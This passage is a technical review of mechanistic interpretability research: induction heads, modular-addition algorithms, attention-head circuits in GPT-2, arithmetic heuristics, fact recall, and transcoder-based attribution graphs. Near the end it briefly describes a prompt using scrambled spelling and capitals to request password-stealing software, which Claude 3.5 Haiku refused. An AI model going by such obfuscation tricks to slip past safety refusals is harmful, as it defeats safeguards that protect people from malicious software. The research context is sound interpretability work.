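"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports causal evidence from small attention-only models, where removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its full-scale models and relies largely on timing. Induction heads form abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and over the same period the loss difference rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss). The paper notes that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model first learning to compose layers.

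Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is strong evidence that induction is the minimal mechanism for in-context learning, though a large model may have others as well.

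They also changed the definition of an induction head to a behavioural one, because weights are much harder to analyse when there are MLP layers between the attention layers. A head counted if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and made that token more likely to be predicted. Finding such heads in a large model shows that the behaviour is present, but not that the two-step circuit produces it.

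Later work has mostly confirmed that induction heads matter for copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing these heads harms a model's recall of items in order more than removing random heads does.

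The broader claim has less support. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new case. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Because the two kinds overlap somewhat in behaviour, the researchers removed each while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, which did about as little damage as removing random heads.

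Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from using different measures. In all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Model size also affects the results. The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, so studying only that model would have missed the difference seen in larger ones.

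Induction heads could still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this link by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for any token that an induction head could predict. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model trained without reward for the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%.

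The model still learned tasks that need more than copying, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. By the end of training, it averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. It did develop some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small role for them. But this kind of learning evidently doesn't require strong ones to appear suddenly.

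In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split between the two measures in 3-billion-parameter models. They also compared an ordinary model with one that grew during training by duplicating its layers and one that applies the same layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, so a mechanism's importance can vary with how a model gets its depth, even at the same size and on the same training data.

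The omitted MLP layers matter even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from a 70-million-parameter model, and the model's score for in-context copying fell by 1.41. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered the score by 2.16. The comparison is a bit unfair because a whole layer is much bigger than one head, and removing it may disrupt a lot besides copying. Still, the result rules out the idea that the attention circuit can do the job regardless of what happens to the MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs while its core principle stays the same. That seems right for copying, but the two-layer model was a poor guide to in-context learning in general.

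### Can a simpler architecture learn a different algorithm?

Besides doing less than the full model, a simplified model might do the same task in a different way. The best-known example is *The Clock and the Pizza*, in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. One version had ordinary attention, and the other had a constant attention pattern, so its attention layer could only average its inputs.

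Both versions placed the numbers around circles, with a number a at the point E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing. The network adds the two angles in what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had described. Adding the angles requires multiplication, since cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the input.

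Constant attention cannot, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second network used another method, the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint of the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The MLP layer then has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in, and this takes only an operation like an absolute value. The first factor makes the sum harder to identify because it moves the midpoint towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint exactly at the centre although their sums differ.

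Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different spacings. When the researchers kept only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the ordinary network got every sum right. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

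Two later papers dispute what had looked like clear evidence that a small change in architecture can change the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Each group of neurons in the networks responds to regularly spaced numbers, roughly every fourth number in one case, and the groups together identify the answer.

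In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the neurons with the same spacing as a group, rather than one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

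If they are right, the network with constant attention was a fair guide to the ordinary one after all. But they also trained a network that received the two numbers side by side rather than added together, and its neurons formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc. They group both shapes in one family and count the algorithm as the same, but the difference would probably matter to someone predicting the effect of changing a particular neuron. Reaching this understanding of one-layer networks that add numbers below 59 took two and a half years, so claims that a large model uses "the same algorithm" as a toy one deserve some suspicion.

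### Models trained to be simple

Another approach keeps every type of component but trains the model so that its parts are easier to interpret. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers of 2025, the models behind Gao's circuits of half a dozen parts, have few connections between their parts. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead restricts the neurons of a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream, but only the eight most active at each token position pass on their values.

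Sparsity makes the neurons much easier to interpret. The researchers had a language model describe what activates each neuron, then use the description to predict where else the neuron would fire. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. Widening the ordinary model to match the sparse model's number of neurons raised it only to 66.7%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity.

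Their main example of a circuit completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", which the full model gives a probability of 0.98. Some neurons in the circuit respond to words such as "for" and "something", others respond to a character's hunger, and later ones promote "eat". With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability, a faithfulness of 0.95. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same faithfulness, with a median of 12 neurons.

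These circuits are impressively small, but the 11 neurons are not the whole mechanism. When the researchers zeroed only those neurons, the model still gave "eat" about a one-in-five chance, so other neurons can partly do the same job. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, and the test zeroes only neurons, so the attention heads keep working in full. The circuit therefore leaves attention unexplained, whereas Elhage and colleagues explained attention in models without MLP layers.

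As with Gao's circuits, the result does not show how common such circuits are in ordinary models. The comparison by Korznikov and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they are common. Their sparse model and the ordinary one predicted text equally well but had very different neurons, so a network evidently doesn't need the readable form to perform well.

In one attempt to connect the two, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron came to mix about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition predicts this mixing, and the result shows how compression could turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones. But a model that learns directly from text has no sparse original to copy, so its neurons may not be mixtures of similarly readable units.

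## Studying only the attention heads of a full model

Researchers can also keep the MLP layers of an ordinary model running and explain only its attention heads. The circuit they find is then part of the model they wanted to understand. But the MLP layers still contribute to every measurement, so a circuit made only of heads can score well even when the MLP layers perform the hardest part of the task.

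### Why researchers start with the heads

Only attention heads move information between token positions, and many tasks depend on such movement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this reason for concentrating on heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Heads are also convenient to study because there are relatively few of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, compared with almost 37,000 MLP neurons, so researchers can feasibly remove each head in turn. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that researchers can disable one head and leave the others working because each computes its attention independently. A head's OV circuit is also linear, and its attention pattern shows which words it draws on.

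Attention patterns are less informative than they look. Kadem and Zheng describe studies from 2019 in which very different attention patterns produced the same predictions, and removing the most-attended words often made little difference. Researchers who study heads have therefore come to rely on ablation, and use the patterns to form hypotheses.

Researchers also had reason to hope that some circuits consist mostly of heads, since a pair of heads is enough for induction. Studying only the heads remains common. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced signals between heads in GPT-2 small and left MLP layers to future work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains a logic task by three kinds of head: some attend to the commas between statements, some gather information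 within a statement, and some retrieve the words "True" and "False".

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit of this kind is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

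A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that implement roughly this rule.

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Four induction heads, which rely on two previous-token heads, provide much the same information.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information. It enters the queries of the heads in the next step.
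3. Three name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. The information from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Two negative name movers do the opposite of the name movers and lower the score of the name they attend to. The last eight heads are backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

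The analysis also revealed something that the simple rule leaves open. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by copying these heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the word signal is correct, 0 if it names an unrelated person and −1 if it names the other person. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With both reversed, it gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model therefore depends more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

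This account also suggested that repeating the right name should make the model fail, since the circuit was thought to work by detecting repetition. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. Inserting another mention of "John" instead did not cause this problem. The prediction held, though they admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

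### What the faithfulness score leaves out

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is a good score, but when they searched for weak points, they found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than the full model, or the reverse.

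The MLP layers stayed active throughout this test. When Wang and colleagues measured how one head affects a later one, they also included every route that passes through MLP layers. An arrow in their diagram can therefore represent a head's unchanged output or a version that several MLP layers have transformed.

They did check the MLP layers separately. Removing any single layer after the first did little harm. Removing all of them at once changed the logit difference from 3.56 to about −1.1, which means the wrong name had the higher logit. The first result seems to justify leaving the MLP layers out of the analysis, but the second contradicts that. Self-repair may explain the difference, if the remaining layers compensate when one is removed.

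The researchers used mean ablation, which keeps whatever is constant in these layers' output. The joint result therefore also shows that the model depends on something in that output that varies with the names or with the repetition. Wang and colleagues list the effect of MLP layers among the things they do not understand.

The role of the first MLP layer is easier to explain. Removing it alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, but at that depth a token's residual stream still contains mostly information about the token itself. Wang and colleagues treated the layer almost as part of the embedding. To check that name movers copy names, they fed them the residual stream from just after the first MLP layer. The right name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

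So the head-level account explains well how information about the names travels, but it doesn't show that heads perform the task by themselves. This distinction matters because the task is still a standard test for new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, used it partly because researchers could compare their findings with the known circuit.

### Comparing years

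*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used the same tracing method on the same model but allowed MLP layers into the circuit. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which a sensible completion is a number above 32. GPT-2 put 81.7 percentage points more probability on such numbers than on the others.

The researchers looked for the responsible parts by changing the start year to 01 along one route through the model at a time. A part that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, many of which are wrong. The largest direct effects came from the last four MLP layers and one head. Seven heads at the end of the sentence supplied those layers with the start year.

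If Hanna and colleagues had studied only the attention heads, they would have seen them attend to "32" and write "32" into the final position more strongly than any other token. This resembles what the name movers do, so the natural conclusion would have been that GPT-2 copies the start year, which would mean it predicts that wars end in the year they begin.

The MLP layers make the comparison. Two of them raise the scores of all the years above the start year, and the last layer raises the scores of roughly the next fifty years, which gives the war a plausible length. When only the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

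No single neuron could make this comparison. A neuron can only scale one fixed output vector, so it always promotes and demotes the same years relative to one another, but the correct years change with the start year. Hanna and colleagues examined the 3,072 neurons in one layer and found that the outputs of the ten most important, added together, produced a rough version of greater-than.

The circuit also explains a mistake. Given a sentence in which the war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in the year "17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still favours numbers above 32. The heads retrieve the relevant number, so the mistake apparently lies in how the MLP layers use that number, and studying the heads alone would not reveal it.

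### Arithmetic

The gap is wider in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, chiefly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Three heads contributed to all four basic operations. At the equals sign, one attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number, and each copies the information there. With three more heads for each operation, the circuit kept about 97% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%.

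The six heads only supply the inputs for subtraction. This test kept every MLP layer, as the test of the indirect-object circuit did, so it doesn't show that the heads do the subtraction themselves. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. The classifiers succeeded only at the final position and only from the middle of the model onwards, where the MLP layers have the strongest effect on the answer.

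The 97% is higher than the 87% for the indirect-object circuit, although the two scores use somewhat different measures. Yet the indirect-object heads output the answer, while the heads that score 97% output the question. So if the MLP layers keep running, a high score for a set of heads can't show that those heads perform the central step.

Nikankin and colleagues describe what the MLP layers do as a "bag of heuristics", unlike the method children learn at school. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and makes the answers that fit it slightly more likely. For example, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, which raises the likelihood of answers such as 158. Others respond when a number is even or has particular digits, or when the two numbers are equal. The right answer becomes the most likely one because many of these small effects add up.

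About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep performance high. The researchers classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics, counting a neuron if at least 60% of the prompts that affected it most fitted a pattern on their list. That standard is fairly generous, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the patterns themselves. The causal evidence is better, because removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that heuristic should help, and by less on other prompts.

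The analysis found no general procedure for subtraction. A description of the heads alone would have been accurate, but it could have led readers to assume that the model fetches two numbers and then subtracts. It would also have left out the source of the model's errors. On prompts the model got wrong, many heuristics applied, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less than on prompts it got right.

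### Recalling facts

Recalling a fact involves attention and MLP layers more evenly. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), when a model completes "Serena Williams plays the sport of", the residual stream at "Williams" comes to encode many things related to her over the early and middle layers. Later layers then extract the relevant one at the end of the prompt. In GPT-2, attention did most of this extraction, but MLP layers did some of it in 31.3% of the queries.

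*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorted the extracting heads by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the name and promote facts about the person, including ones irrelevant to the sentence. Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, without favoring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. The model outputs "tennis" because the name and the relation both raise its score, while only one of them raises the score of her nationality or of "football".

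An analysis of these heads would show that the model looks up her sport from her name, but not how the sport came to be stored there. The heads read from a representation that earlier layers have already enriched. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this enrichment mainly to the MLP layers and gives a simplified example, in which one large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. Someone who wants to know why a model has a fact wrong would need to study those layers, because the heads may be extracting the stored fact correctly.

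More recent research broadly supports this division of labour. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes studies in which attention heads route information during recall and relation-specific neurons lie largely in MLP layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) examines transformers that learned to memorize sequences. Their heads specialized in fixed positions and passed reusable information about the context to the MLP layer.

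But the division may depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled attention and MLP outputs in several model families. Recall depended mostly on early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and mostly on early attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. This doesn't prove that Qwen's attention layers store facts, because disabling early attention might also stop a model from joining "Serena" to "Williams" and so from identifying the subject. Still, the difference between models is a good reason not to assume that a result from GPT-2 holds for another family.

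### Heads that act through neurons

In the year and arithmetic tasks, heads supply information that later MLP layers use to compute the answer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studies how individual heads and neurons work together in this way. The paper notes that the indirect-object mechanism works only when the next word is already in the text, whereas a model usually has to produce a new one.

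They began with neurons whose output vectors closely match the embedding of one token, so the neuron promotes that token whenever it fires. For each neuron, they collected the texts that activated it most. They then took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights to find the heads that helped activate it.

One neuron in GPT-2 promotes "as". A particular head activates it in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". Another neuron promotes "number". One head activates it for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another head activates it for identification, as in "passport number".

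Studying either part alone would be misleading. The head detects a kind of phrase and the neuron turns this into a word, so the head's direct effect on the logits could be small. The neuron promotes the same word in both contexts, so its output doesn't show that the model distinguishes them.

It's unclear how common such neat pairs are. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head is active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on new texts. The average score was 0.575 in the largest GPT-2 they tested, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The clear examples are real, but most heads were hard to describe this way.

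### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) is the most detailed recent analysis of this kind. It covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. Each prompt lists sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and ends with a new sentence to label. The model could not have learned what these labels mean here during training, so it must infer their meanings from the examples.

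In Gao and Gao's account, the model uses the prompt as a small memory. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety reader heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them, like induction heads that match a class instead of a word. Two other groups of heads regulate this process. One detects whether any label has appeared twice. If its signal is missing, the reader heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and retrieve nothing useful. The other group, which they call brakes, lowers the score of the label that appeared most recently.

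They measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. To test the circuit, they kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a different prompt. They did this only at the last position, so the earlier positions, where the memory forms, ran normally. They replaced only head outputs, so the MLP layers kept running at every position.

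The first full version of the circuit had 79 heads and kept about 60% of the margin. (The separate results range from 49% to 77%, depending on the labels and on how the researchers replaced the other heads.) They then added 110 heads that they had found by using meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. The larger circuit did better than the intact model:

| Heads kept in Qwen3-4B | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, labels like "zorp" |
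|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

A circuit can outperform its model if the omitted parts lower the correct answer's score. Suppose some heads add 5 to that score and others subtract 3, so the model scores 2. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5, which overestimates the model's score by 3. Gao and Gao's circuit outperformed the model for a similar reason, because the late heads they left out also lower the score on balance.

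By this standard, the larger circuit describes the model's margin less accurately. The 79-head circuit is off by 0.28 and 0.47, and the 189-head circuit by 0.89 and 1.26. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the absolute difference between circuit and model, which counts an overshoot as an error. They also included the negative name movers in their circuit, although these heads reduce its score.

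Heads that lower the score may have a purpose. When Gao and Gao removed the 24 brakes in their circuit, the average margin nearly tripled, but the model then favoured whichever label had come last. The brakes had been correcting for the order of the examples. Gao and Gao report that the heads outside the circuit include more brakes, but they still call the circuit complete in the layers where retrieval happens, because removing the other heads there does no harm. That seems too lenient, since a head that changes the answer is part of the computation whether it helps or hurts.

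The MLP layers matter in this task too. About 40% of the signal that the readers write reaches the output through late MLP layers, which Gao and Gao include in the circuit. Removing the other MLP layers reduced the margin by 1.1 nats with arbitrary labels and 3.8 with meaningful ones, compared with Qwen's full margins of about 1.6 and 5.4 on such prompts. Gao and Gao found that the meaning of the label words influences the answer largely through parts of the model outside their circuit.

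They also treat the class of each sentence as an input, so their circuit leaves out the step where the model recognizes "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as a complaint. This step limits what the model can learn. For example, the models never learned to label words by their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. On such tasks, the researchers found no simple representation of the class inside the model. When they inserted a suitable signal by hand for one of these tasks, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the retrieval heads could use information that the earlier layers had not provided.

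Gao and Gao also built a three-layer model with no MLP layers and set its weights by hand. It retrieves the right labels and switches retrieval on and off as the account predicts. But they gave the model each sentence's class in advance. Attention is evidently enough to look up a label once something else has classified the sentence.

### When the omission is safe

Leaving out MLP layers is safest when the model only has to choose which word to copy from the prompt, such as a name or a made-up label. Tasks like giving a year later than 1732, subtracting one number from another or recalling a tennis player's sport don't meet this condition, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

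Studying only the attention heads also works better when the choice depends on properties that attention can compare almost directly, such as whether two tokens are the same or what their positions are. If the model must first work out the property being compared, such as the tone of a sentence, a head-level account can explain only what happens after that.

Researchers can check the first condition by converting the heads' output at the last position into logits. If the top token is the answer, the heads may well perform the central step. If it is a value used to compute the answer, like the "32" in the year task, a later layer must be transforming it. If the output is weak or unreadable, the head may be acting through a neuron.

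Removing the MLP layers together is a more demanding check than removing them one at a time, which can hide what they do jointly. The indirect-object circuit fails this check, even though the task meets both conditions. Leaving the MLP layers out of that circuit is safe for claims about which heads carry the names and how they select one, but not for the claim that those 26 heads are how GPT-2 solves the task.

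## Replacing MLP layers with sparse features

In the year and arithmetic tasks, MLP layers performed the central step, and researchers could describe it only by sorting through hundreds of neurons. This approach is hard to repeat for most behaviours because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a transcoder to imitate the MLP layer and explain its sparsely active units instead. This lets them include MLP layers in the circuit, but the circuit then describes a model with transcoders in place of those layers. It explains the original model only if the two work in the same way.

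### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder by two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that the MLP layer reads, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly x activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A simple MLP layer has the same form, but a transcoder has many more units, and training pushes most of them to zero. The training loss is

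‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalizes any difference from the real layer's output, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, reconstructs a vector from itself, so it can describe what the vector contains but not how an MLP layer computed it. To trace a feature before the layer to a feature after it, a researcher would still have to go through thousands of neurons, whose responses change with the input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one prompt. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

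With transcoders, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same position is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder vector of i and e_j is the encoder vector of j. Only z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed, so a researcher can read it from the weights. Applying the same calculation to token embeddings shows which tokens activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish surnames.

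Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. There is also some evidence that transcoders can recover a layer's real parts, though it comes from a layer that had sparse parts by design. *Sparse Transformer* tested transcoders on the dense layer that had learned to imitate a sparse one, where the right answer was known. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder (identical directions score 1).

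### The cross-layer transcoder, step by step

Training one transcoder per layer tends to produce long, repetitive circuits, because models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

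Each feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU gives zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The difference lies in the decoders. A feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one, so the imitation of layer ℓ's output adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce

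Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

where y^ℓ is the real MLP output, c is a constant and W_dec,i^ℓ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at one, the penalty roughly counts active features.

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

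Swapping every MLP output for its imitation produces the replacement model. Attention works as usual, but each layer now reads the imperfect output of earlier imitations, so errors can compound. This model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the harder test prompts. The match rate depends heavily on the model and the prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small Qwen model on its own task prompts.

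For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then turn this into a local replacement model by adding the errors back and freezing attention and normalization. They use it to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which sums all the linear routes from the first feature's decoders to the second feature's encoder. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

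Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node to sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, A² contains the influence that travels along two edges, A³ along three, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. On one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 when they kept 95% of the influence. They then group similar features by hand.

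*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". This supports the view that the model works out the state first, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

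Explaining a model's answer with sparse features assumes that a few features are enough to account for the answer, that inactive features don't matter, and that a replacement that matches the MLP layer's outputs also computes them in the same way.

### How much a few features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors take up. The completeness score, which differs from the completeness of a circuit, is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's influence, that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that leads back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 80% of its own input from a token and 20% from another error. The completeness score is 0.80, and the replacement score is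 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Ameisen and colleagues scored an example graph that ends in the word "telephone". With cross-layer transcoders, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so errors were the source of almost two fifths of the influence on the answer. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. These figures describe only one graph, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found, in a 2025 collaboration among five organizations, that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores.

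An error node has no incoming edges, so any path that reaches one stops there. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace what had triggered the refusal. This failure isn't surprising, because the transcoder was trained on more ordinary text. But safety researchers would particularly want to understand strange prompts, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write them.

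Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The errors are also uneven across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on a 36-layer Qwen model. With ten active features in each layer, the transcoder left about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Intermediate steps such as "Texas" may therefore be harder to capture than the words at either end. Letting the transcoder distribute the same total of 360 active features freely across layers reduced the average error only from 27.64% to 27.07%.

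Sparsity can also change the form of an explanation. Goodfire applied a cross-layer transcoder to the "war lasted from the year 17.." task in GPT-2. One feature was active only for start years from about 06 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the start year, and some responded to whether the year was odd or even. The original neurons, which Goodfire used for comparison, work across the whole range of years. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from training the transcoder to be sparse. If so, the transcoder has split a general comparison into special cases, each of which a researcher could mistake for a separate rule in the model.

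### Features that stay inactive

Suppose a "can't answer" feature normally has an input of 3, and a feature for a familiar name adds −5. The input becomes −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays off. An attribution graph shows only active features, so it would omit both this feature and the suppression that kept it off.

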